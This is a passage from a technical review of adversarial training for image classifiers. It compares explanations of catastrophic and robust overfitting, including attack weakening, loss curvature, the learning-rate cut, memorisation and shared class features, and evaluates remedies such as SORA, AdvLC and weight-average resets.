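If the loss bends downwards sharply enough, FGSM's perturbation makes an image easier to classify. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call the result an abnormal adversarial example, meaning one whose loss is lower after the gradient step than at the random starting point.

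They counted these examples during FGSM training with random starts and a budget of 16/255. A few existed before the collapse, and the loss around them was less linear than around other examples. Their number rose 19-fold in epoch 9, when the network collapsed, and peaked in epoch 10 at about 66 times the earlier level. In epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 training steps.

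A simple model of the loss shows why training on such examples stops working as a gradient penalty. Let s be the slope of the loss along FGSM's step at the start, and c the rate at which that slope falls. If the step has length 1, the loss changes by s − c/2 over the step.

| Network | Slope s | Curvature c | Loss change at the end of the step | Largest rise along the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
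| Nearly linear | 4 | 1 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Curved | 4 | 10 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Steeper and more curved | 8 | 20 | −2 | +1.6 |

In the nearly linear network, the easiest way to reduce the added loss is to reduce the slope. In the curved network, the added loss is negative, and doubling both slope and curvature lowers it further, from −1 to −2, because the extra curvature reduces it by more than the extra slope increases it. However, the gradient is now twice as large, and an attack that stops at the peak does twice the damage.

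Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network, and the distorted network produces more of them. Part of their evidence is that the perturbation's effect on the class scores surged for the abnormal examples one epoch before it surged for the rest. Leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This fits the simple model, since leaving them out removes the incentive to add curvature but does not penalise the curvature already there.

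Their remedy is a penalty that grows with the share of abnormal examples in the batch, how far the loss falls on them, and how much more their scores change than those of normal examples. It needs no extra backward pass and prevented collapse in their experiments, but Teymourian and colleagues found that a version of it reached only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST.

### Overfitting to one step size

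Teymourian and colleagues found further evidence of this shape by testing a collapsed network at budgets other than the 8/255 used in training. The table compares the collapsed network's CIFAR-10 results with those of a network trained with SORA, their single-step method.

| Attack budget | Collapsed, FGSM | Collapsed, PGD | SORA, FGSM | SORA, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% | 68.97% |
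| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% | 43.97% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.40% | 28.45% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 32.92% | 14.17% |

A step of 3/255 harms the collapsed network far more than one of 5/255. The longer step jumps over a peak in the loss close to the image, as in the networks with masked gradients that Gomes plotted. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to resist perturbations of roughly the size it trained on, but fails on smaller ones in the same direction.

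PertAlign, the cosine between the gradients at the two ends of the attack's step, gives some warning of the collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged around batch 3,825. Local gradient alignment fell at the same time. The share of abnormal examples rose only after the accuracies had diverged.

A quadratic loss would produce the same order of events. The slope along the step has to fall to zero and then become as steep in the opposite direction before the loss at the end of the step drops below its starting value. The gradients therefore disagree well before most examples become abnormal. The few abnormal examples that Lin and colleagues saw before the collapse may come from images around which the loss was already unusually curved.

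SORA chooses its step size from r, the slope at the end of a step of size α divided by the slope at the start. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at a distance of

α / (1 − r)

and this is where the loss peaks. If r is −1 after a step of 8/255, the peak is at 4/255. If r is 0.5, the peak is at 16/255, and if r is 1 or more there is no peak ahead, so the method takes the largest step it allows.

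In practice, SORA estimates r from previous batches, because using the current batch would require another pass through the network. It replaces α in the formula with a constant of 0.02, about 5/255, and limits the result to twice the budget. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and this limit, starting from a random point. SORA does not cut the total perturbation back to the budget, so some pixels change by more than ε.

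On CIFAR-10, the computed step size stayed at its maximum almost throughout training, so the adaptive rule rarely lowered it. SORA reached 48.64% accuracy under PGD-10, about the same as the 48.73% of N-FGSM, an earlier method that adds strong noise before the gradient step. The rule mattered much more on PathMNIST, where SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM only 1.90%.

### Whether varied perturbations help

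Teymourian and colleagues argue that FGSM training collapses partly because its perturbations vary too little in size and direction. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that diversity is not crucial. Their best evidence is N-FGSM, which adds noise of up to twice the perturbation budget. Its gradient step is as long as FGSM's and its typical change per pixel is about 1.5 times as large, yet it avoids collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets where FGSM fails, so shorter perturbations cannot be the explanation. Varied perturbations might be, because lowering the loss at one distance from the input would not protect a network against all of them.

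SORA's own ablation on PathMNIST gives less support to variety:

| Version of SORA | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 45.56% |
| Without random sampling | 45.35% |
| With a clamped step size | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive step size | 17.23% |

Removing random sampling lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it by 28. An adaptive step also varies during training, but it mainly stops the attack from overshooting the peak.

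The two sets of results are compatible if varying the perturbations is one of several ways to avoid collapse. The experiment with PGD at the edge of the budget shows that a multi-step attack does not need varied perturbations, and the experiment with a fixed step of 7/255 shows that a single-step attack can do without them at a moderate budget. Neither experiment rules out that strong noise helps when the step is too long for the linear approximation to hold.

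### Pan's weight-drift account

Pan studied the network's weights instead of the attack. He trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. After each batch, this average moved 0.05% of the way towards the current weights.

The collapse happened between two consecutive checkpoints. Accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11%, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions from 0.82 to 0.00, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Throughout this period, the network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10, with a cosine of 0.75–0.83. This result depends on recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, without which the averaged network performs no better than chance.

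More frequent checkpoints showed that the cosine started to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness did. They also showed that gradient masking can make a weak attack misleading, since accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

To find out what separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, Pan moved in a straight line from the average w̄ to the current weights w:

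w(t) = w̄ + t (w − w̄), with t from 0 to 1

At each point along the line, Pan recomputed the FGSM attack and measured both the training loss and accuracy under PGD-10. He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every line. On the lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, mostly in the last part of the line. Pan concludes that no high-loss barrier separates robust weights from collapsed ones, and that the loss barely pushes the weights back.

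### Why training does not recover

Pan criticises earlier explanations for focusing on the attack or the loss and not explaining why training cannot recover. This seems too harsh, because once FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, the loss under FGSM contains almost no information about the network's vulnerability, so minimising that loss does not push the network to become more robust. Pan similarly describes the end state as training on effectively clean images. The interpolation additionally shows that robust weights are still close by and can be reached along a path of nearly constant training loss.

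The flatness of the path may also depend on the training recipe. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns part of the target probability to the wrong classes. If the smoothing spreads the 0.4 evenly over all ten classes, the loss cannot fall below about 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30. A change of 7.5% would be between an eighth and a fifth of the gap between those two values. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the loss under FGSM fell when the collapse began, which suggests that training can push a network towards collapse.

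Pan's explanation has a similar difficulty. Pan attributes the drift to random noise in the updates, which averaging over many steps would cancel out, but also finds that in plain FGSM training the drift has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. This bias implies that something is pushing the weights in that direction, and abnormal examples are an obvious candidate.

Nor is collapse always final. Teymourian and colleagues show a run in which the network collapsed, recovered for a while and collapsed again.

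### Resetting the weights to their average

Because the averaged weights are robust, resetting to them could remedy the collapse with little extra compute. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, he replaces the weights with their average. He waits at least three epochs between resets and allows at most five resets per run.

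The threshold needs to be low enough to trigger a reset in the first epoch of a collapse. Accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but it always dropped by at least 9.6 in the first epoch of a collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

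Pan combined the reset with a training method that also penalises differences between the scores on clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% on the same benchmark but took about twice as long. Resetting one of the failing runs at a fixed epoch, without detecting a collapse, worked almost as well (49.99%), so the benefit comes from the averaged weights rather than the detection rule.

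The remedy does not rescue plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights alone. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence, since by Pan's calculation they are consistent with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59.2% while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 25.6%, so the rule would never have triggered.

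### Collapse as a backdoor

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network learns to associate it with a class. In their account, FGSM's perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class, and the network learns to recognise it through a separate pathway. This would explain why a collapsed network can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images.

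To test this, they added a training loss term that discourages perturbations from resembling their class average. At a budget of 16/255, final accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 0% to 34%. A penalty on unusually large weights also prevented collapse. One epoch of training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, but they warn that the collapse tends to recur. In the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) similarly attributes collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" and disrupts them by perturbing the weights.

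The backdoor account is plausible but not well established. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely in collapsed networks, which is hard to reconcile with each class having a distinct pattern. They reply that the patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations. Their remedies might also work for other reasons, since many constraints on the network prevent collapse.

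### Which images lose robustness first

The collapse affects different images at different times. Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images at successive checkpoints, using the same random starting points each time, and recorded when each image became vulnerable and stayed so for three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image.

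The images lost early had smaller margins: the correct class's score was less far ahead of the next best. At the first checkpoint, before the network collapsed, their median margin on clean images was 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the other images. A second, independently trained network showed the same pattern. The orders in which the two networks lost the images had a rank correlation of 0.48, so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

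The early failure of small-margin images does not help much in deciding between the explanations of collapse. A small change in the scores is enough to misclassify these images, so they would be among the first to fail after almost any loss of robustness. Tracking them separately also gave no earlier warning than the average over all images. Pan's measurements were made on held-out images, so they do not show which training examples drive the collapse.

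## Why the penalty weakens during longer training

Training against a multi-step attack such as PGD-10 usually avoids the sudden collapse of single-step training, but it still suffers from robust overfitting, the gradual fall in robust accuracy on test images that usually begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Li and Spratling attribute part of this decline to a weakening of the implicit gradient penalty. They describe a chain of effects:

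1. The loss around the images becomes more curved as training goes on.
2. FGSM and PGD follow the input gradient, so they find weaker perturbations where the gradient changes quickly.
3. Weaker perturbations add less to the loss, so the implicit penalty on slope and curvature weakens.
4. Input gradients can then grow, and robustness on test images falls.

A weaker penalty also lets curvature grow further, so the process can feed itself.

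The chain explains why robust overfitting gets worse, but not why it starts. Li and Spratling attribute its onset to minimising the clean loss, which is part of the adversarial training objective. They point out that ordinary training shows a similar pattern. As a network trains on clean images, attacks raise the loss by increasingly different amounts on training and validation images, even though the network has almost no robust accuracy to lose. This gap was wider than in adversarial training.

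### Measurements over 200 epochs

Li and Spratling trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a budget of 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They tracked the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, the curvature of the loss and the effectiveness of the training attack relative to PGD-50. They measured curvature by summing the absolute values of the Hessian's top 20 eigenvalues, each of which is the curvature along one principal direction. The Hessian doesn't capture the kinks of a ReLU network, so they also measured local gradient alignment and trained a second network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. All three measures followed the same trend.

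Curvature rose and the attacks became less effective throughout training, as the chain predicts. This is only a correlation, and almost everything about a network changes over 200 epochs. The timing also fits the chain poorly, because the attacks were already losing effectiveness before epoch 100, when robust accuracy on test images is normally still steady or improving. Either the weakening matters only beyond some threshold, or something else happens when the learning rate drops.

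The input gradients complicate the last step of this explanation. After the first cut, the gradients on training images diverged from those on validation images. Late in training, the gradients shrank on the training images, the only ones the penalty acts on. A probable reason is that the loss gradient shrinks as the network's predictions on its training images become more confident. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they cannot explain the divergence.

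### Weakening the attack on purpose

To test whether weaker attacks cause higher curvature, Li and Spratling computed PGD-20 perturbations for a robust network's training images. They weakened these perturbations in one of two ways, then trained the network on the resulting images for one epoch.

- **Shrinking.** Multiplying the whole perturbation by a factor k multiplies the slope term by k and the curvature term by k².
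- **Flipping signs.** Reversing a randomly chosen share p of the pixel changes multiplies the slope term by 1 − 2p on average. Flipping 10% of the signs leaves 80% of the slope term, and flipping half leaves nothing.

Li and Spratling flipped at most half the signs, because beyond that the perturbations were no longer adversarial and catastrophic overfitting occurred. With both methods, the less effective the perturbations were, the more curved the loss was after the epoch. Because Li and Spratling controlled the strength of the perturbations, this is evidence that training on weaker perturbations causes the loss to become more curved. It does not establish that PGD-10 weakens enough by itself during a normal run to have a similar effect.

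They also tested the reverse, whether curvature makes attacks less effective. They measured FGSM and PGD-10 on the networks from the previous experiment and on training checkpoints with random noise of varying strength added to the weights. In every case, effectiveness fell roughly in step with rising curvature, and faster for FGSM than for PGD-10. The noise experiment shows that the two don't merely change together during training. However, noise in the weights also changes the size of the gradients and the network's accuracy, so the experiment does not isolate curvature as the cause. The reference attack, PGD-50, also follows gradients and may itself weaken on a highly curved loss, in which case the measured fall is too small.

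### Changing the weight of the clean loss

Another experiment concerned the supposed origin of robust overfitting. Li and Spratling trained networks with single-step attacks from a random start and subtracted part of the clean loss:

L(x + δ) − αL(x), with α from 0 to 1

This objective equals (1 − α) times the clean loss plus the full loss increase, so a larger α puts less weight on fitting clean images without weakening the penalty. As α grew, the gap between the losses on attacked training and test images narrowed.

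The intervention shows that the weight on the clean loss affects the gap, but a narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network. With α = 1, a network that has learned nothing and gives the same output for every image has a loss of zero, and therefore no gap between training and test images. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the network fits the training images less well.

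Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, instead added the clean loss to two training methods designed to prevent robust overfitting. Clean accuracy rose, robust accuracy fell, and more training images ended up with a very small loss. This agrees with Li and Spratling's result, although a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would produce much the same results.

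Li and Spratling also added a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient to ordinary training, with no attack. Stronger penalties produced smaller gaps between the losses on attacked training and test data. This is causal evidence that penalising gradients narrows the gap, as the third and fourth links require.

### AdvLC

If a rougher loss aggravates robust overfitting, smoothing it should help. Li and Spratling's method for this, adversarial logits consistency (AdvLC), penalises changes in the class scores, or logits, between the clean image and the attacked one:

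1. For every image in the batch and every class, compute the absolute difference between the clean and attacked scores.
2. Keep the N largest differences in the whole batch and ignore the others.
3. Add them up, multiply by a constant λ, and add the result to the batch's loss on the attacked images.

With 100 images and ten classes, a batch has 1,000 differences, of which Li and Spratling kept the largest 100. Ignoring small differences is meant to protect clean accuracy, but it also leaves some images without a penalty in a given batch. AdvLC reuses the perturbation already computed in training, so the time per batch rose only from 0.326 to 0.337 seconds. Another advantage is that, unlike the loss gradient, differences in scores do not fade when the network becomes certain of the correct class.

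The benchmark used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, followed by the final gradient norm and curvature on test images. Every row after the first adds a method to PGD-10 training.

| Method | Best | Final | Drop | Gradient norm | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 alone | 46.50% | 40.42% | 6.08 | 30.90 | 0.117 |
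| Squared gradient penalty | 46.45% | 41.90% | 4.55 | 21.20 | 0.051 |
| CURE | 46.24% | 42.38% | 3.86 | 17.90 | 0.020 |
| GradAlign | 45.01% | 38.96% | 6.06 | 28.27 | 0.063 |
| LogitAlign | 46.59% | 43.42% | 3.17 | 22.03 | 0.038 |
| Consistency | 48.11% | 47.66% | 0.45 | 14.77 | 0.026 |
| KDSA | 47.92% | 46.15% | 1.77 | 19.40 | 0.050 |
| AdvLC | 48.73% | 45.11% | 3.62 | 18.03 | 0.033 |
| KDSA with weight averaging | 49.58% | 49.26% | 0.32 | 16.79 | 0.042 |
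| AdvLC with weight averaging | 50.55% | 49.73% | 0.82 | 13.90 | 0.018 |

LogitAlign attacks an image and a random neighbour of it, and penalises differences between the resulting scores. Consistency does something similar with an augmented version of the image, such as a cropped or recoloured copy. KDSA trains the network to imitate two teachers, one trained normally and one adversarially.

AdvLC raised the best robust accuracy by 2.2 points and the final robust accuracy by 4.7, but final clean accuracy fell from 83.58% to 82.23%. It reduced robust overfitting without eliminating it. Consistency had a lower best robust accuracy than AdvLC but a final one 2.6 points higher, and it took almost twice as long to train. AdvLC had the highest final robust accuracy only when combined with weight averaging.

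AdvLC also raised the final accuracy of FGSM-N, a single-step method, from 34.19% to 42.71%. Its best accuracy was 47.07%, slightly above that of PGD-10 training, and each batch took about a sixth as long. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, AdvLC raised accuracy under a 50-step version of APGD from 19.74% to 22.64%.

These results support smoothing as a remedy, but curvature alone predicts the drop rather poorly. The squared gradient penalty and KDSA ended with almost the same curvature, yet robust accuracy dropped by 4.55 points with one and 1.77 with the other. CURE ended with lower curvature than Consistency, but its drop was more than eight times as large. Over the ten rows, the rank correlation with the drop is 0.59 for curvature and 0.81 for the gradient norm. The higher correlation for the gradient norm does not show that large gradients cause the drop, because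 a network that has lost robustness on test images tends to have large gradients there anyway.

### Why aligning the gradients does not help

GradAlign's results are the hardest to reconcile with the curvature account. It nearly halved the curvature of the PGD-trained network, from 0.117 to 0.063, but robust accuracy dropped by as much as it did without GradAlign and ended lower. With FGSM-N, GradAlign cut curvature by two thirds, from 0.230 to 0.074, but the drop in robust accuracy only shrank from 7.58 to 7.08 points.

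Li and Spratling argue that the penalty weakens because GradAlign makes neighbouring gradients point the same way without making them smaller. In the PGD-trained network, the gradient norm fell by less than a tenth.

Low local gradient alignment and robust overfitting are different problems. Misaligned gradients make a single-step attack ineffective, but PGD-10 depends much less on alignment because it recomputes the gradient ten times. Better alignment on the training images also gives no guarantee about how steep the loss is around unseen images.

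The chain could still hold if PGD-10 was effective enough without GradAlign that aligning the gradients had little to restore, but then the weakening of the attack can explain only a small part of the drop.

### The cut in the learning rate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, explain robust overfitting mainly by the learning rate. When they trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at a constant rate, robust overfitting did not appear before the end of the run. Whenever they cut the rate, overfitting began immediately, and larger cuts made it worse. This is strong evidence that cutting the rate causes robust overfitting to start when it does. The steady weakening of the attack does not explain that timing.

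They describe training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. A smaller learning rate lets the trainer fit finer detail, so the network can memorise the patterns that the attack adds to the training images. To check this, they saved adversarial examples that fooled the network at epoch 60 and tested them on later checkpoints. The network still misclassified over 75% of them when the learning rate was not cut, but classified most of them correctly after a cut.

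Memorising these patterns can cause errors on test images. Suppose the attack makes a training image of a cat look slightly like a dog to the network. If the network memorises that image as a cat, it learns to associate a dog-like pattern with cats. An attacker can then use this association to make the network classify a test image of a dog as a cat. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that training errors from one class to another before the cut predicted test errors in the opposite direction after it. The correlation was close to zero in runs without a cut.

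Their remedies include strengthening the attack after the cut. Budgets above 8/255 reduced robust overfitting, and 12/255 worked well with weight averaging, but 16/255 harmed robustness. The reduction in overfitting also fits Li and Spratling's explanation, because a larger budget both strengthens the gradient penalty and makes the perturbations harder to memorise.

Robust overfitting became more severe as the perturbation budget for the whole run increased to about 10/255, then less severe up to 20/255. This result is harder to explain with the causal chain, because curvature matters more at larger budgets. If curvature were the main cause, one would expect robust overfitting to keep getting worse.

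### Memorised labels and small losses

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) also blame memorisation, in this case of labels. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that no network should be certain of their class after an attack. The one-hot labels of these hard examples act like noisy labels, and Dong and colleagues argue that memorising them makes the network less robust.

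Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the drop under AutoAttack from 5.90 points to 0.97 and raised final accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62%. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label in the same way, left a drop of 4.63 points. So the benefit seems to depend on softening the right labels, as expected if their explanation is right.

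Dong and colleagues also tested curvature directly. They trained networks with various regularisers, on either true or random labels, and compared each network's largest curvature in input space with the gap between its robust accuracy on training and test data. Networks with lower curvature did not reliably have a smaller gap, and those trained on random labels could even have lower curvature than those trained on true ones. Flatness with respect to the weights predicted the gap better. Random labels are an extreme case, though, and comparing finished networks does not show whether rising curvature does harm within a single run.

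Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They attribute robust overfitting to images whose loss stays small under attack, mainly those whose loss became small after the learning rate was cut. They suggest that some perturbations become too weak to be useful as the network becomes more robust.

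This resembles Li and Spratling's chain, in which the loss under attack is small because curvature makes PGD miss a damaging perturbation. In the explanation by Yu and colleagues, however, the loss is small because the network has learned to resist the attack, so no damaging perturbation exists within the budget. Attack effectiveness would be low in the first case and close to 1 in the second, provided the reference attack is strong enough.

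Hameed and Buesser combined the remedies from the two studies. Temporal ensembling alone gave a final accuracy of 48.95% under AutoAttack, and perturbing the weights to raise the loss on small-loss images gave 49.96%. Using both gave 50.46%, half a point more than the better method alone. The two remedies may work partly through the same mechanism, even though the explanations behind them conflict.

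### Features shared between classes

More recently, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposed that the network learns features shared between classes early in training and later abandons them to reduce its training loss further. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish both cars and trucks from cats, but they also raise the score for "truck" on an image of a car, which the loss penalises when labels are one-hot.

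The similarity score compares how much each last-layer feature contributes to different classes' scores on attacked test images. It sums the positive cosines between these contributions over all 90 ordered pairs of different classes. The score fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, or from an average of 0.28 per pair to 0.10, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. When the network learned from a teacher's soft labels, similarity and robust accuracy both changed little. In training with larger budgets, similarity peaked lower and fell less, which matches the milder robust overfitting at those budgets.

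The evidence from real networks is mostly correlational, so Wei and colleagues add a mathematical model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. They prove that above a certain perturbation budget, minimising the robust loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, although a positive weight would make correct classification under attack more likely. Label smoothing raises the budget at which this happens.

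The model explains why the training loss can favour a less robust solution. It does not explain why accuracy differs between training and test images, because dropping a useful feature should lower accuracy on both. Wei and colleagues attribute the rising accuracy on training images to memorisation.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a somewhat different result for test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the end of training. The network still classified these images correctly without an attack, which suggests that it had kept the useful features but also memorised noise that an attacker could exploit. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding if the memorised noise mainly changes how the network responds to attacked images, because they measured only those.

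### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Recent tests of the curvature account are indirect. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the network's activation functions bend. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10 and lower on either side, so both too much and too little curvature seem harmful. They found this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with three training methods, though with only one run per setting. They attribute the harm to sharper minima with respect to the weights, and their Hessian measurements also concern the weights, so they do not test whether curvature with respect to the input weakens the attack.

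*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues that a sufficiently large learning rate biases training towards lower curvature in input space. Cutting the rate would remove this bias, which could let curvature grow just as robust overfitting begins. This link to robust overfitting is still a conjecture, because the paper is about the stability of explanations for a model's predictions.

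A more decisive experiment would keep the budget at 8/255 and replace PGD-10 with a much stronger attack after the learning rate is cut. If ineffective attacks cause most of the decline, robust accuracy should stay roughly steady. If memorisation is the main cause, the decline should continue, because a network can also memorise its response to strong perturbations. Wang and colleagues' experiment with larger budgets cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict that a larger budget helps.

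The soft-label explanation needs a similar control. KDSA, which trains on its teachers' predictions, more than halved curvature in Li and Spratling's benchmark, so its success could support either the soft-label or the curvature explanation. Comparing soft and one-hot labels at matched curvature would separate the two. The shared-feature explanation still needs an experiment that preserves those features while keeping one-hot labels and the same attack.

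Frequent checkpoints around the cut would also help, as they did for catastrophic overfitting. They could show whether attack effectiveness, the similarity between classes or the memorisation of old adversarial examples changes before robust accuracy starts to fall. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists several competing explanations for robust overfitting, including the stability of training and the complexity of what the network has to represent.

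## Which examples the penalty acts on most

Several explanations of robust overfitting focus on particular training images, such as those with doubtful labels or those whose loss stays small under attack. The implicit gradient penalty also differs from image to image, because each image contributes its own loss increase to the training average. An image on which the attack fails therefore contributes almost nothing to the penalty, and training barely flattens the loss around it, whether the image is robust or the attack has missed a harmful perturbation. In a linear model, FGSM always finds the worst perturbation, and a short formula gives each example's contribution to the penalty.

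### One example in logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It gives an input x the score w · x and predicts the class from the score's sign. The margin m = y(w · x) is positive if the prediction is correct, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The model gives the wrong class a probability of σ(−m), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The input gradient is −σ(−m) y w, so its ℓ1 norm is σ(−m)‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the first-order penalty on this example is cσ(−m), where c = ε‖w‖₁. All examples share the same weights, but σ(−m) is small when the model is confidently correct, so the penalty on those examples is close to zero.

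The exact result is just as simple. The worst perturbation lowers the margin from m to m − c, so the loss under attack is log(1 + e^(c−m)). A gradient step with learning rate l changes the weights by

l · σ(c − m) · (y x − ε sign(w))

Training on the clean example would change them by l · σ(−m) · y x. The attack thus does two things to the update:

- It raises the multiplier from σ(−m) to σ(c − m). The y x part moves the weights towards the example, which raises its margin.
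- It adds the part −ε sign(w), which moves every non-zero weight towards zero and so reduces c, the damage an attack can do.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles et al., 2019) derives the same structure for ℓ2 attacks, where the shrinking part points along the weight vector. Both parts of an example's update have the same multiplier, so the examples that contribute most to the fitting also contribute most to the shrinking. The two parts can pull a weight in opposite directions, but if the step is small, together they always raise m − c, the margin that remains after the attack.

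Suppose the weights are (3, 2) and the budget is 0.2, which makes c equal to 1. Of two examples with label +1, (0.5, −0.5) has a margin of 0.5 and (1, 0.5) has a margin of 4. Per unit of learning rate, the first example changes the weights by 0.622 × (0.3, −0.7), or (0.187, −0.436). The second changes them by 0.047 × (0.8, 0.3), or (0.038, 0.014). The shrinking part of the change subtracts 0.124 from each weight for the first example and 0.009 for the second.

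The table adds a misclassified example with a margin of −2. "Update weight" means the multiplier σ(−m) or σ(c − m).

| Margin | Update weight, clean | Update weight, attacked | Growth factor | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 2.64 | 0.03 |

The attack adds about 16 times as much loss to the example with a margin of 0.5 as to the one with a margin of 4. Because c is 1, the clean update weights are also the first-order penalties. These rank the three examples correctly but understate the penalty on each, because the first-order formula is linear and the loss gets steeper as the margin falls.

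### Whether hard examples gain influence

Hard examples are those with small margins. In the table, the attack increases the difference between the update weights for margins of 0.5 and 4 from 0.360 to 0.575, but reduces their ratio from about 21 to 13. Hard examples therefore gain influence relative to easy ones when the weights are compared by difference, but lose it when they are compared by ratio.

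*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures an example's difficulty by the length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, which is the update weight times the length of the input. It assumes that all inputs have almost the same length, so difficulty depends mainly on the update weight. Theorem 2 concerns a logistic model with weights of length 1 and two correctly classified examples of the same class, at distances d₁ < d₂ from the decision boundary. If the attack lowers both scores by the same amount c, and c is less than (d₁ + d₂)/2, the difference between the two gradient lengths is larger under attack than without one.

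The gap stops growing when c reaches the limit in the theorem's condition. For margins of 0.5 and 4, it peaks at 0.704 when c is 2.25. Beyond that, a stronger attack raises the easy example's weight faster than the hard one's, which is already close to its maximum of 1. At c = 4.5, the gap is back to its starting value of 0.360. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds up to d₁ + d₂, twice the limit that Lee and colleagues state.

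Their Corollary 3 states that the gap is wider when the easy example is easier, and that it grows with attack strength within the same limit. They describe the growth as proportional to difficulty and to the budget, but they prove only that the gap increases.

The ratio, by contrast, falls steadily as c grows for any two examples with different margins, and it approaches 1 because a strong enough attack makes every example hard. The easy example's weight also grows by the larger factor, 2.64 against 1.65. The largest absolute gain goes to examples with a margin of c/2, which is 0.5 here. The misclassified example gains only 0.072 because it already had nearly full weight.

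An example's absolute weight determines how far it moves the parameters at a given learning rate. Doubling the learning rate doubles the gap between two examples but leaves their ratio unchanged, so the direction of the combined step depends on the ratio, along with the number of examples of each kind. In a batch with one example at a margin of 0.5 and 20 at a margin of 4, the low-margin example has 51% of the total update weight without an attack and 40% with one, even though the attack raises its own weight by two thirds.

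Lee and colleagues looked for the effect in the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. They measured difficulty here by how often models misclassified an image during training. They trained networks with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and computed the length of the difference between each predicted probability vector and the one-hot label, which approximates the gradient length. The difference stayed small for the easy images at every budget and grew markedly with the budget for the hard ones.

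That comparison changes the weights as well as the budget, because each budget produces a different network, whereas the theorem holds the weights fixed. The comparison within the PGD-trained network is a closer test, and there the attack increased the error more for hard images than for easy ones. Both results support the claim about absolute differences, but neither shows that hard images take up a larger share of the update.

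### The end of training on separable data

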